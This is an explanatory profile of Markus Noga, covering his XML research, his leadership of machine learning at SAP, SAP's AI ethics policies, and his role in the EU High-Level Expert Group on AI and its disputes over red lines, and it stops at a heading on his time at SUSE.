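# Markus Noga: machine learning at SAP, the EU expert group on AI, and later career

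## How did Markus Noga come to lead machine learning at SAP, and what did the unit build?

Markus Noga is a German computer scientist and software executive. In the second half of the 2010s he led machine learning at SAP, the German maker of business software, and during that time he joined the European Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence. IONOS, the cloud company where he became chief technology officer in 2023, publishes an outline of his career. With the dates that other biographies and news reports add, it runs as follows:

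- 2003: doctorate in computer science, University of Karlsruhe
- about 2004 to 2011: consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton
- 2011 to 2020: SAP, where he was vice president for machine learning by November 2016 and senior vice president by September 2018
- June 2018: appointment to the EU expert group
- 2020 to 2023: SUSE, a Linux company, most recently as general manager of its Linux business
- April 2023: chief technology officer of IONOS

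SAP mainly sells enterprise software, the programs a company uses to manage its finances, purchasing, personnel and logistics. When a factory orders steel, for example, the software records the order, adds the delivery to stock and lists the bill for the accounts department to pay. Lehnert (2018), one of SAP's chief architects, wrote in the slide deck *Applied Machine Learning at SAP* that the company had more than 388,000 customers, including 91% of the 2,000 companies in Forbes's global ranking.

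Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. SAP's *Enterprise Machine Learning in a Nutshell* (2016), the announcement of a free online course, recommended it for high-volume work that is hard to write rules for. Large companies have a lot of such work in their accounts, along with years of records of how employees handled it. Noga made this data the core of SAP's pitch. In a company blog post (SAP, 2016), he said that more than 70% of all business transactions touch an SAP system and that data is "the fuel for machine learning". By his later account, though, the models in SAP's standard programs learned from the data of selected customers who worked with SAP on development.

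### From Karlsruhe to SAP

Noga trained in a branch of computer science other than machine learning. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Markus Noga* lists a 2003 doctorate in engineering under Gerhard Goos, with a thesis called *Optimierung der Verarbeitung von Dokumenten* ("Optimising the processing of documents"). A ten-page summary of the thesis is one of 21 in the German Informatics Society's volume of distinguished dissertations for that year, according to dblp's *GI Ausgezeichnete Informatikdissertationen 2003*.

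*Lazy XSL Transformations*, a conference paper by Schott and Noga (2003), illustrates what optimising documents involved. XML is a text format in which a document forms a tree. For example, a catalogue contains chapters, and a chapter contains entries. XSLT is a language for turning one such tree into another, and programmers often chain several transformations together. In the paper's example, the first step removes mythical animals from a list, and the second removes those with small populations. The usual interpreters of the time finished the first step and stored its whole output before starting the second, so someone who wanted a single entry had to wait for all of them.

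Schott and Noga's interpreter computes output only when it is requested. At first the output tree is little more than a placeholder, which stores an instruction and everything needed to resume it. When someone requests the first entry, the interpreter runs just far enough to produce it and leaves a new placeholder for the rest. In a chain of steps, the earlier steps also do less work, because each produces only the parts that the next one needs. This is safe only if the order of computation cannot change the result, so much of the paper shows that XSLT meets this condition, apart from a few features, such as debugging messages, that Schott and Noga set aside.

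They then timed their lazy program against two established ones, Saxon and Xalan, on a 2.4-megabyte document, varying the share of the result that was read. Saxon took at least twice as long to produce its first piece of output. The lazy program's advantage shrank as the share rose and disappeared at around 95%. In another test, the first step produced an endless tree and the second step needed only part of it. Only the lazy program finished. The comparison left out XT, reputedly the fastest Java interpreter, because Schott and Noga could not determine whether it could chain steps without writing intermediate files. They also conceded that searching the entire result removes the benefit. *Lazy XML processing* (Noga, Schott and Löwe, 2002) had already applied the same approach to reading XML files, where it helped as long as the user needed no more than about 80% of the document.

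This research was on programming languages and involved no machine learning. After his doctorate, Noga joined Booz Allen Hamilton as a consultant to broaden his business horizons, as he told Chowdhry (2024) in *IONOS*, an interview for the website Pulse 2.0. He stayed about seven years and reached the rank of principal, according to SAPinsider's *Meet the Expert*. His published biographies leave out his clients and projects from those years.

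Noga joined SAP in 2011, in his words "to bring business and technology together". Before working in machine learning, he was a director in the Corporate Strategy Group and vice president for New Business & Portfolio, according to his teacher biography for *Enterprise Machine Learning in a Nutshell*, a course on SAP's own platform, openSAP. As vice president, he drove the launch of the SAP HANA Enterprise Cloud.

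HANA, SAP's database system, is very fast because it holds data, up to entire databases, in a server's working memory instead of fetching it from disks, as Hernandez (2013) explained in *SAP Unveils HANA Enterprise Cloud*. It also needs servers with far more memory than usual. With the Enterprise Cloud, customers could have SAP run those servers for them. SAP (2013) announced the service on 7 May 2013. A customer would buy the software licences, SAP's experts would work out which programs would gain most from the move, and SAP would transfer them and start a monthly subscription. Florida Crystals, the first pilot customer to run SAP's core business programs there, said its move took two months. A blog post from SAP (2013) the day after the announcement described a private cloud with four data centres, split between the United States and Europe.

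The press release quotes Vishal Sikka, the board member responsible for technology, and does not mention Noga. The evidence for Noga's role comes from his biographies and his statement to Chowdhry that he launched the service with his team. Such limited evidence is normal for a manager at this level, but it makes his personal contribution hard to judge.

### Taking over machine learning

SAP founded its first AI unit in 2014, according to SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, a later article about the company's AI ethics work. The article does not name the unit's head, and the date of Noga's appointment is unclear. The earliest firm evidence of his role is from 24 November 2016, when *Finally intelligent!*, an article in E3 Magazine, a trade magazine for SAP customers, gave his title as Vice President Machine Learning. A week later, SAP's blog post described him as head of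 machine learning for the whole company. So he probably took over between the cloud launch in 2013 and the autumn of 2016. By September 2018 he was a senior vice president, according to an SAP announcement carried in TelecomTV's *SAP becomes first European tech company to create ethics advisory panel*.

There is no reliable figure for the size of the unit. On an undated page, Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) put SAP's machine learning lab in the city at about 95 people, but that figure covers only one site. According to Anjum (2017), in *SAP chooses Singapore for its global Innovation Centre for Machine Learning*, SAP had picked the city as its worldwide centre for this work.

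In 2016, E3 Magazine called SAP's first steps in machine learning modest and unambitious compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Google and IBM were spending. It also criticized SAP for looking for business uses instead of doing basic research. SAP was indeed focused on business uses. Noga told SAP's blog that the strategy was to make all of the company's business programs intelligent and to put that intelligence inside the programs employees already used.

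### What SAP Leonardo Machine Learning sold

From 2017, SAP sold the unit's work as SAP Leonardo Machine Learning. Leonardo was a wider brand that also covered blockchain and the Internet of Things (machines and sensors that send data over a network).

Much of the range was embedded machine learning, meaning that SAP built a trained model into a standard business program so that customers did not have to build their own. SAP (2017), a sales presentation from May of that year, included programs that sorted customer complaints and proposed answers, identified customers likely to leave, and measured how much exposure a sponsor's logo got in video footage. Another program ranked job applicants, and SAP promised, without giving evidence in the presentation, that it would reduce the recruiter's personal bias. A model trained on past hiring decisions may learn the prejudices in them, and the company's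 later article on AI ethics gives recruitment as the best-known case of discrimination by software.

SAP offered a toolkit, the SAP Leonardo Machine Learning Foundation, to customers who wanted something of their own. Lehnert's deck divides it by how much work the customer does. A customer could use a finished service unchanged, retrain one on its own examples, train a new model, or bring a model from elsewhere and run it on SAP's platform. Training used specialised Nvidia computers, as an Nvidia manager explained in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, SAP hope to bring on the digital renaissance*. The report came from a 2018 SAP event, and NetApp, another supplier, sponsored the coverage.

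One of Lehnert's examples is a company that receives photographs of broken products and has to find each one in a catalogue of more than 40,000 items. One service converts the photograph into a set of numerical features, and a second scores their similarity to those of the catalogue pictures. SAP's 2017 presentation gives a made-up example in which model A scores 92%, model B 75% and model C 60%, and an employee can choose among them. Lehnert also describes a bookseller that sorted school books by age, grade and topic, and a system that read the labels on oil drums before shipping. Some of the services behind these projects were only planned or at an early test stage in May 2017, so the toolkit grew quickly. The presentation doesn't include any error rates or measured savings.

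Noga's teams also built chatbots and tools for robotic process automation, in which a program carries out a clerk's routine steps in other software. SAP had bought a company called Contextor for the automation work. Automation bots can work entirely from fixed rules, so the number SAP shipped is a poor measure of how much machine learning its customers used.

### Matching a payment to its invoices

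The SAP Cash Application, one of the first products, shows how an embedded model works. Companies have to work out which bank transfer settles which invoice. In an invented example, a customer owes three invoices of €1,000, €2,450 and €400, and a transfer of €3,381 arrives with the note "April, less disc." A rule that looks for equal amounts finds no match. An experienced accountant remembers that this customer pays several bills at once and deducts 2% for paying early. The first two invoices total €3,450, which comes to €3,381 after the discount.

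A programmer could write a rule for this customer, but not for thousands of customers with different habits. The Cash Application is instead trained on past payments and the invoices to which accountants assigned them. It learns which signs indicate a correct match, then compares each new payment with the list of open invoices and proposes a pairing. SAP's general scheme for machine learning ends with a feedback stage, which here would mean that accountants' corrections become new training examples. The 2017 presentation describes both proposing matches and clearing payments automatically. It does not give the confidence threshold for clearing a payment without an accountant, or the model's error rate.

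Noga described a weakness of this method in an interview with ASUG, an association of SAP's customers. A payment model that worked in central Europe did not necessarily work in the Nordic countries or in Asia-Pacific, and SAP had to expand its models substantially with data from those regions. This is a general problem with embedded machine learning, because the customer does not have to build a model but depends on the supplier having data from similar businesses.

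### Company figures and the end of the brand

In the same interview, which appears to date from 2019, Noga said that SAP's programs had about 100 embedded machine learning functions and would have 70 more by the end of the year. He also said that the number of bots in S/4HANA, the company's main business suite, would rise from six to around 50. These are SAP's own counts of its features, and they don't show how many customers had switched the functions on or what they gained from them.

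Noga's leading example of gains was Mapal, a German toolmaker that extracted information about materials, tools and suppliers from scattered paper and PDF documents into digital form. He said Mapal's handling of materials and tools improved by more than 20%, but did not give the starting point or explain how the improvement was measured. He credited the project partly to two other products, SAP Leonardo IoT and SAP Cloud Platform, so it is weak evidence for the machine learning business in particular. He gave no figures on results for the French telecoms company SFR, whose chatbots answered customers around the clock, or for Daikin, a Japanese maker of air conditioners.

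Färbinger (2023), the publisher of E3 Magazine, judged Leonardo much more harshly in *Multiple SAP defeat*. He recalled that Bill McDermott, then SAP's chief executive, had expected the brand to bring in more revenue one day than the company's classic business software. Instead, Färbinger wrote, SAP invested little, told its customers little about what was possible, and finally discontinued Leonardo. His main example is Trumpf, a machine maker and SAP customer that built its first machine learning application on Microsoft's cloud. The application picked up the sound of a machine tool through a mobile phone's microphone and searched it for signs of a fault.

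Färbinger was writing a polemic, with some personal disappointment in it, since his publishing house had planned a monthly Leonardo magazine that never got beyond a pilot issue. He gives no investment or revenue figures. He criticizes the whole Leonardo brand, including the Internet of Things business, which other managers ran, and does not mention Noga. Still, the Trumpf case is real, and it is hard to reconcile with SAP's argument that knowing its customers' data gave it a natural advantage, because customers' accounts do not include the sound of a machine.

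The brand did disappear, but parts of the technology continued under other names. Noga told ASUG that SAP had already combined the Machine Learning Foundation with another product, SAP Data Hub, to form SAP Data Intelligence. openSAP retired its course on the Foundation in August 2023, marked the content as outdated and referred students to the newer SAP AI Core and SAP AI Launchpad. SAP also kept the approach of building AI into standard programs, and its article on AI ethics still describes the company's AI that way.

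## What did Noga say AI could do, and what did responsible use require?

Most of Noga's public statements about AI date from 2018 and 2019, when part of his job was to promote SAP's products. Interviewers mainly asked him how companies should get started with machine learning, so he talked much more about its uses than its dangers.

Noga was wary of the term "artificial intelligence". On 22 May 2018 he told Reese (2018), on *Voices in AI*, a podcast from the technology publisher GigaOm, that textbooks mostly define AI by analogy with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define. He described human intelligence as the ability to deal with the unknown, bring structure to the unstructured and answer novel questions resourcefully. He joked that AI is "always three to five years out of reach". He preferred to focus on machine learning and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered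 neural networks) because they were already useful.

By that standard, a program that matches payments to invoices is hardly intelligent, because it relies on similarity to past cases. SAP used the word more freely in its marketing, and so did Noga. He said "You simply cannot escape intelligence" in SAP (2018), a company blog post published shortly before SAP's customer conference that June.

### Automation, conversation and intelligence

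In an interview with the news site TechRepublic at the following year's conference, SAPPHIRE NOW in May 2019, Noga sorted companies' uses of machine learning into automation, conversation and intelligence (Bayern, 2019, *How organizations can make the most of machine learning*).

Automation here means robotic process automation, which Noga compared to factory robots taking over repetitive tasks, and conversation means chatbots. Noga argued that a few topics account for many enquiries, so a bot can handle the routine ones and leave the difficult ones to staff. SAP (2019), the company's report on his conference talk, states that conversations with bots are more than three times as fast as conversations with humans. It does not explain how the speed was measured or how often the bots' answers were right.

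Noga used "intelligence" to mean small models inside a business process that learn from its data and help with its decisions. He thought they were most valuable wherever a company has to make a decision, such as which banner advertisement to show or whether to offer credit to a customer. The three categories overlap in practice. Shawn Brodersen of the IT company HCL Technologies, who joined Noga on stage, described a bot for employees' personnel questions that combined them all.

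Noga mentioned the advertisement and the credit decision together in his answer, but a bad credit decision can deny someone a loan, which is more serious than losing a click on a badly chosen advertisement. He said that the model would supplement human decisions. That offers some protection, but it depends on whether employees have the time, information and authority to overrule the model, which he did not discuss.

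### "Fairy dust" and the payment model

In the 2019 interview with ASUG, the SAP customers' association, Noga said the biggest myth about machine learning was that people could sprinkle it over a problem like fairy dust to make the problem disappear. He thought machine learning required good engineering, good data science and attention to the technology's limits. Customers who believed the myth, he said, needed "very careful expectation management".

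He most often named data as the limit. He told Bayern that a company should first ask whether it has any, because one that still has to collect it starts half a year to a year behind. The company should then ask where machine learning would be worth the most, he said. In AI Business' *SAP*, a November 2018 interview, he called the availability of data the main obstacle for global companies. They need many good examples in digital form, and their internal rules must allow the data to leave the company, since the supplier mostly trains the models on its own servers.

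Noga told ASUG that any bias or imbalance in the data will show in the algorithm's performance. His example was SAP's payment-matching model, which did not always carry over from central Europe to other regions. He did not say what differed, but one plausible cause is the way people label payments. Nordic invoices often carry a reference number for the payer to copy into the transfer, whereas a German customer may type a short note. A model that has learned to interpret notes would then have little text to interpret in Nordic payments.

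An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose SAP tested a model on 1,000 payments, 900 from central Europe and 100 from the Nordic countries, and the model matched 95% of the first group correctly but only 60% of the second. It would get 915 right, or 91.5% overall, but a Nordic customer would find four matches in ten wrong. Anyone who buys such a model therefore needs test results for businesses like their own.

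Noga said that once SAP had added data from the other regions, customers received a model "proven to work well across geographies", but he gave no error rates from before or after the change. SAP's *What does the rise of artificial intelligence mean* (2018), a company blog post by another author, reports that automatic matching of invoices and payments rose from 70% to 94% in a few weeks. These figures appear to be the share of payments that the software matched, correctly or not, and the post does not break them down by region.

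The example illustrates reliability well, but it leaves out most of what makes fairness to people difficult. A payment usually has a correct match that an accountant can find, so more data from Norway will tend to help the model match Norwegian payments more accurately. Records of lending or hiring also contain the judgments of the people who made the decisions. If a bank has turned down nearly everyone from one district, it has hardly any evidence of whether those applicants would have repaid, and more records of the same kind won't provide it.

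In its first AI ethics policy, SAP (2022) listed several sources of bias. Data can carry existing discrimination into a model, developers can build in their own preconceptions when they choose its features, and a sample can fail to represent the people or businesses the company will use the model on. Noga's story concerns only the unrepresentative sample. In SAP's later article on AI ethics, his former colleague Sebastian Wieczorek argued that the system as a whole has to guarantee a fair evaluation. According to the article, rules for training data cannot do this alone.

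### Jobs and public concerns

Noga's main point about jobs was that bots free people for more valuable work. In the June 2018 blog post, he also promised companies "significant cost savings per incident" in customer service, but he didn't say how much of the saving would come from employing fewer people.

His colleagues were more explicit. The blog post with the matching figures, from 1 November 2018, compares machine learning to a pocket calculator, which frees people from long division to work on harder problems. As evidence, SAP cites a study in which 26% of companies using AI reported job increases and 16% reported reductions. These figures count companies, so a small firm that hires one person counts as much as a large one that dismisses a thousand. The post also says that after the spinning jenny was introduced, more than 300,000 less-skilled workers replaced about 8,000 skilled artisans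 in the British cotton trade, but it doesn't say what happened to the artisans.

SAP's finance chief, Luka Mucic, also expected new types of jobs to replace the lost ones, according to an AFP report of 18 September 2018 in the Saudi Gazette. The union IG Metall responded to the debate that day by calling on companies to consult employee representatives before introducing the technology. Noga does not discuss employee consultation in his interviews.

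Noga discussed public concerns about AI most fully with AI Business. He traced them to uncertainty about whether companies can use autonomous systems fairly, responsibly, transparently and in line with data protection law. He recommended that every software vendor examine the ethical and social effects of new technology and join the public debate. He pointed to the guidelines that SAP, Google and Microsoft had already written.

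No known statement by Noga from these years addresses catastrophic risk or humans losing control of AI. His interviews with AI Business, TechRepublic, ASUG and SAP's bloggers do not mention either. If he discussed them anywhere, it was most likely on Reese's podcast, an hour-long show that, according to GigaOm's *About Voices in AI Podcast*, covered jobs, inequality and sometimes conscious machines.

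### SAP's guiding principles

The guidelines Noga had in mind were two months old. In September 2018, SAP published seven commitments on AI:

1. Follow the company's values, including its human rights commitments.
2. Design for people, with software that supports their talents.
3. Help businesses move "beyond bias", which includes requiring technical teams to understand what data quality a problem demands.
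4. Be transparent, and tell customers what a system is for and where its limits lie.
5. Uphold quality and safety standards by testing software under real-world conditions.
6. Protect data and privacy.
7. Engage with wider questions, such as economic redistribution, the meaning of work and AI companions.

A steering committee of nine senior SAP leaders wrote them. SAP's announcement, which TelecomTV carried, does not name the nine, so it is unclear whether Noga was one of them. It quotes Mucic and mentions Noga only for his appointment to the EU expert group.

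SAP also set up an outside advisory panel, and claimed to be the first European technology company to do so. The first five members were the theologian Peter Dabrock, the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, the ethics adviser Susan Liautaud, the neuroscience consultant Nicholas Wright, and Henning Kagermann of the German engineering academy acatech. Although the panel was meant to be external, Kagermann had once been SAP's chief executive.

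The September commitment on transparency, that customers will learn about a system's inputs, capabilities, purpose and limitations, was more modest than what Mucic had offered earlier in the year. Färbinger (2018), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported Mucic's promise that SAP would disclose its machine learning algorithms, and wrote that the company's board members did not have the faintest idea about AI. The tone is harsh, but the promise does have a problem. A model's behaviour depends largely on numbers learned from data, so a rejected job applicant would find out little from the algorithm alone.

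Even that fits awkwardly with one of the selling points Noga gave AI Business, that people using SAP's ready-made applications might not realise machine learning was helping them. SAP now requires all of its user interfaces to display a short notice when someone is using an AI feature or looking at its results, according to its web page on responsible AI.

### How far the principles bind the company

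The 2018 text mostly states aims. For example, SAP would "strive" to build inclusive systems and "endeavor to prevent" uses of its technology that conflicted with the principles. The text lists no uses that SAP would refuse outright.

The policy that took effect on 1 January 2022, after Noga had left, turned the seven commitments into rules for staff. According to SAP's training material, it is binding on all employees. Before putting a system into use, staff must define how much it may decide by itself. A human must set its goal, and people must oversee it where its decisions affect someone directly. When staff connect two AI systems, they should test the combination as well as each part. These rules are the closest the policy comes to addressing the problem of control, although they deal with ordinary business software. Many of the other requirements have qualifiers such as "wherever possible".

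Under the policy, cases that a business unit could not settle went to an AI ethics office and the steering committee. Unresolved conflicts moved up to SAP's Sustainability Council, a group of senior managers, and the executive board could allow or prohibit the use. In 2018 SAP had announced that the outside panel would "ensure the adoption of the principles". The 2022 procedure only required the steering committee to align with the panel and obtain its insights, so the panel had no veto.

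SAP (2026), version 3.0 of the policy, has been in force since 15 June 2026. An earlier update had replaced the seven commitments with ten principles adapted from a UNESCO recommendation. Version 3.0 keeps those ten and covers other suppliers' AI that SAP builds into its products, resells or uses itself. The main advance on the 2018 version is a set of "red lines". Employees may not develop, sell or use AI to target people through surveillance, manipulate them unfairly, undermine elections or score people's social behaviour. If employees identify such a use, work on the system must stop.

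The rules are much weaker once the software reaches a customer. SAP promises "reasonable efforts" to deliver systems that comply with its principles, but makes customers solely responsible for using them lawfully and for their intended purpose. In 2022, SAP said part of the difficulty was that customers control their own data, so it may know little about what they do with its products. For instance, it can test a program that ranks job applicants before selling it and still not know that an employer rejects the bottom half of the list without reading their applications. SAP's separate terms for AI do prohibit specific uses, and a contract gives it firmer grounds to act than a statement of principles.

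At SAP, every AI use case goes through an ethics assessment, which includes the product teams' own declarations. The steering committee's twelve current members are all SAP leaders. They include the data protection officer, the chief audit executive and the chief revenue officer for the company's AI business, who has an interest in selling the products under review.

Some checks come from outside SAP. The company holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which covers its internal governance and several products. The certificate applies to the management system, so it does not show whether a particular model treats people fairly. The EU's AI Act is a stronger check because it is law. SAP can rewrite its own red lines, as it has rewritten its principles, but it cannot waive the Act's bans, which it says it has already implemented.

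## What was the EU expert group on AI, and what was Noga's part in it?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 as a panel of outside advisers. The group wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations for AI, and finished its work in July 2020. Noga was one of its 52 original members. He probably helped to lead its work on funding and investment, but there is no known record of anything he said there.

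The Commission had published an AI strategy in April 2018 to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, wrote that so many governments and organisations were writing AI principles that a company operating across the EU could not easily tell which to follow. The Commission wanted a single European set that was practical enough for developers to use.

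### Choosing the members

The European Commission planned for up to 30 members and gave applicants a month to apply, according to its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*. Nearly 500 applied. The Commission appointed 52, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). They were 30 men and 22 women. VentureBeat listed SAP among the companies represented, along with Google, IBM, BMW and Bosch. Members received travel expenses but no pay.

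Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Membership changed over time, and Breton told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) that the final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. The news site EUobserver counted 26 business members out of 56 in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), perhaps because it included replacements. In all three counts, industry was the largest bloc but not a majority.

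### Noga's seat and his task

The Commission offered three kinds of seat. Some members sat in a personal capacity and had to act independently and declare their interests. Others represented an interest that several organisations shared. Companies and other organisations could also hold a seat and nominate someone to fill it. AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decisions, held a seat of the third kind.

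It is unclear whether Noga was appointed personally or as SAP's representative. The Commission's register of expert groups was supposed to show this, but the copy of the entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has no list of members. The Commission's list gave his job title at SAP, which would be natural in either case. The difference matters because a company's representative could properly argue for the company, while someone appointed personally had to act in the public interest.

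The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list Noga among the 44 members present. They summarise the discussion but do not attribute points to individual members. The group's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* made deliberations confidential unless a majority of members and the Commission agreed to open them. This helps explain why little is known about individual members.

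The group split into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for the policy recommendations. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), a set of slides from a meeting in Helsinki that October, lists "Maria & Markus" as rapporteurs for the "Funding & Investment" part of the recommendations. These were probably Maria Bielikova and Noga, the only Maria and the only Markus among the 52 members. The same pair appears in the Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) for 8 November.

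Rapporteurs led a subgroup and its drafting, so Noga probably belonged to the working group on policy. He may also have helped with another chapter, since the slides from the November meeting, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), include a request for everyone to join the core writing teams of two subgroups.

Funding was a large part of the Commission's plan. At the first meeting, an official said the goal was to raise AI investment to €20 billion a year after 2020, with public money attracting further investment. Members wanted simpler access to public funds and better incentives for researchers to stay in Europe, and someone proposed a single large research centre, a "CERN for AI". The recommendations, published in June 2019, included a research roadmap, more research funding and more training for AI researchers, according to Science|Business' *Commission-appointed panel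 publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (2019). The sources don't show which passages, if any, Noga wrote.

The European Commission says the group's mandate ended in July 2020, so Noga's membership ended then at the latest. Later profiles that still list him as a member are out of date. He could have left sooner, because he moved from SAP to SUSE in 2020, and if he held his seat for SAP, the company would normally have nominated someone else. Some members left early, including AlgorithmWatch, which was out by October 2018. No notice of an early departure by Noga is known, but the last firm evidence of his activity in the group is the agenda from November 2018.

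### What the guidelines ask for

The group published a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises these, and in plainer words they are:

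1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and humans should supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers should protect personal data, check its quality and control who can use it.
4. Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with AI, what its limits are and, in terms they can follow, why it reached a decision.
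5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to people with disabilities, and developers should involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers should consider the effects on society, the environment and future generations.
7. Accountability: someone should answer for the results, auditors should be able to examine the system, and people it harms should have a way to seek redress.

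The guidelines are voluntary and include a list of questions developers can use to check their own systems. The group had wanted to test the questions on a few real cases before publishing them, but it had only nine months for the whole document. Instead, it asked organisations to test the list between June and December 2019 and report back through a survey and interviews. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, appeared in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool.

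Take a program that ranks job applicants, and the fifth requirement. Smuha divides it into avoiding unfair bias, making the system accessible and involving the people concerned. A developer might turn that into questions like these, which are an illustration and not the official wording:

- Which past hiring decisions did the model learn from, and which groups are rare in those records?
- Among applicants with similar qualifications, how often does each group reach the shortlist?
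- Can a blind applicant who uses a screen reader fill in the form, so that the program gets the same information as it does from everyone else?
- Did recruiters, applicants and employee representatives have a say before the launch?

Suppose 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications apply, and the program shortlists 30 men and 15 women. Answering the second question reveals the gap, so the developer can look for a cause. Perhaps the model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks because recruiters used to. But to run this check, the developer has to know each applicant's sex, and the third requirement, on privacy, is a reason to collect as little personal data as possible. Under the guidelines, developers should weigh such conflicts openly, and the system should not go ahead in that form if no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

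The list is weak because companies assess themselves. The guidelines don't give an employer buying the program or a rejected applicant the right to see the developer's answers.

The policy recommendations, by contrast, were addressed to EU institutions and national governments. The 33 recommendations covered society, the private sector, the public sector and research (Wired-Gov, *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). They also went further on regulation. According to Smuha, the group asked lawmakers to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. A final document in July 2020 applied the recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

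### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger and another member, Urs Bergmann, were the rapporteurs for "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. In March 2019, three weeks before the final guidelines appeared, Metzinger complained that no non-negotiable red lines were left. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and short of real substance. He defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and said the guidelines were an example of it.

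Metzinger also objected that only four of the 52 members were philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists five, one of them a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy, but philosophers were a small minority on either count. But the same slides describe the guidelines as an excellent first step and much better than anything in China or the United States.

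He later told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had instructed him to remove any mention of "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to walk out if the word stayed. EUobserver does not name those representatives or include a reply from Ala-Pietilä. The final guidelines instead have a section on "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons.

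Other members also complained. Thiébault Weber, who represented Europe's trade unions, told EUobserver that the process was not democratic and that six people from civil society was far too few. Ursula Pachl of the European consumers' organisation BEUC found the recommendations on regulation "watered-down". Access Now, a digital rights group which also belonged to the group, said they fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. Industry did not always get its way, though. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's own AI principles into the text, the others refused, according to Weber and another member, Sabine Köszegi.

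Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology industry association DigitalEurope, defended the group as very diverse. Breton defended it by saying that it needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors because it had to cover investment and business as well as ethics.

Smuha, who gave the fullest reply, wrote that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so it was wrong to blame the group for producing them. The guidelines state that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation, and the group later recommended that lawmakers consider binding rules. Smuha also argued that no single interest could impose its views because the group worked by consensus. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did.

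Her argument about consensus is only half right. The companies could not have forced a text on everyone else, but consensus makes it easier to keep things out, which is what Metzinger accused them of doing. The rules did allow a majority vote if consensus failed, and industry would have needed allies to win one. But a vote would not have helped much against a threat to leave, since the Commission wanted companies to adopt the guidelines voluntarily. Metzinger also signed, so signing evidently did not mean agreeing with every sentence.

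The most heated argument, by Smuha's account, was about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Members argued until the last hour of the last meeting over whether to list it as a risk, and they often did not split along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. Metzinger's slides list the issue as unsolved. The question has since become more pressing. The European Commission says its current scientific panel on AI, most of whose members are academics, held a special meeting in October 2026 on incidents in which people lost control of AI models.

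No known source ties Noga to either side of these disputes. Neither Metzinger's slides nor EUobserver's article mentions him, and his subject appears to have been funding. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) records that members disagreed about regulation and that some thought no new rules were necessary, but it attributes such views only to "some experts". The December draft included a note that it did not prejudge members' individual positions. SAP's presence in the group is not evidence of Noga's views on red lines.

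### From guidelines to law

The Commission endorsed the seven requirements on the day the guidelines came out. This was unusual, because the Commission has around 700 expert groups and seldom responds to their reports with a formal policy statement. The following month the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that also used the term "trustworthy AI". Some of the same experts had worked on both documents, so the similarity is not independent confirmation that the EU group's conclusions were right.

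In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. EUobserver reported that the proposal drew on only five of the seven requirements. In a footnote, the Commission described environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act".

The EU adopted the final Act in 2024. Recital 27, in the Act's introductory text, cites the guidelines and lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles. Several also have counterparts in the binding articles. The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and its rules for high-risk systems cover training data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A developer of the ranking program above would therefore have legal duties on some of the points that the assessment list left to the developer's judgement.

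The Act makes it hard to argue that the guidelines replaced regulation, although they may still have delayed it. It also bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation. Metzinger had wanted red lines of this kind in the guidelines five years earlier.

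## What has Noga done since leaving SAP?

Since leaving SAP in 2020, Noga has worked on infrastructure, meaning the operating systems, servers and networks that other companies' software runs on. He went first to SUSE, which sells Linux, and in April 2023 became chief technology officer of IONOS, a German web hosting and cloud company. His work there again involved AI, because IONOS rents out access to AI models. He has also argued publicly that IONOS has room for customers who want to leave American clouds, but the company's service notices from 2026 partly contradict this.

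### Linux at SUSE

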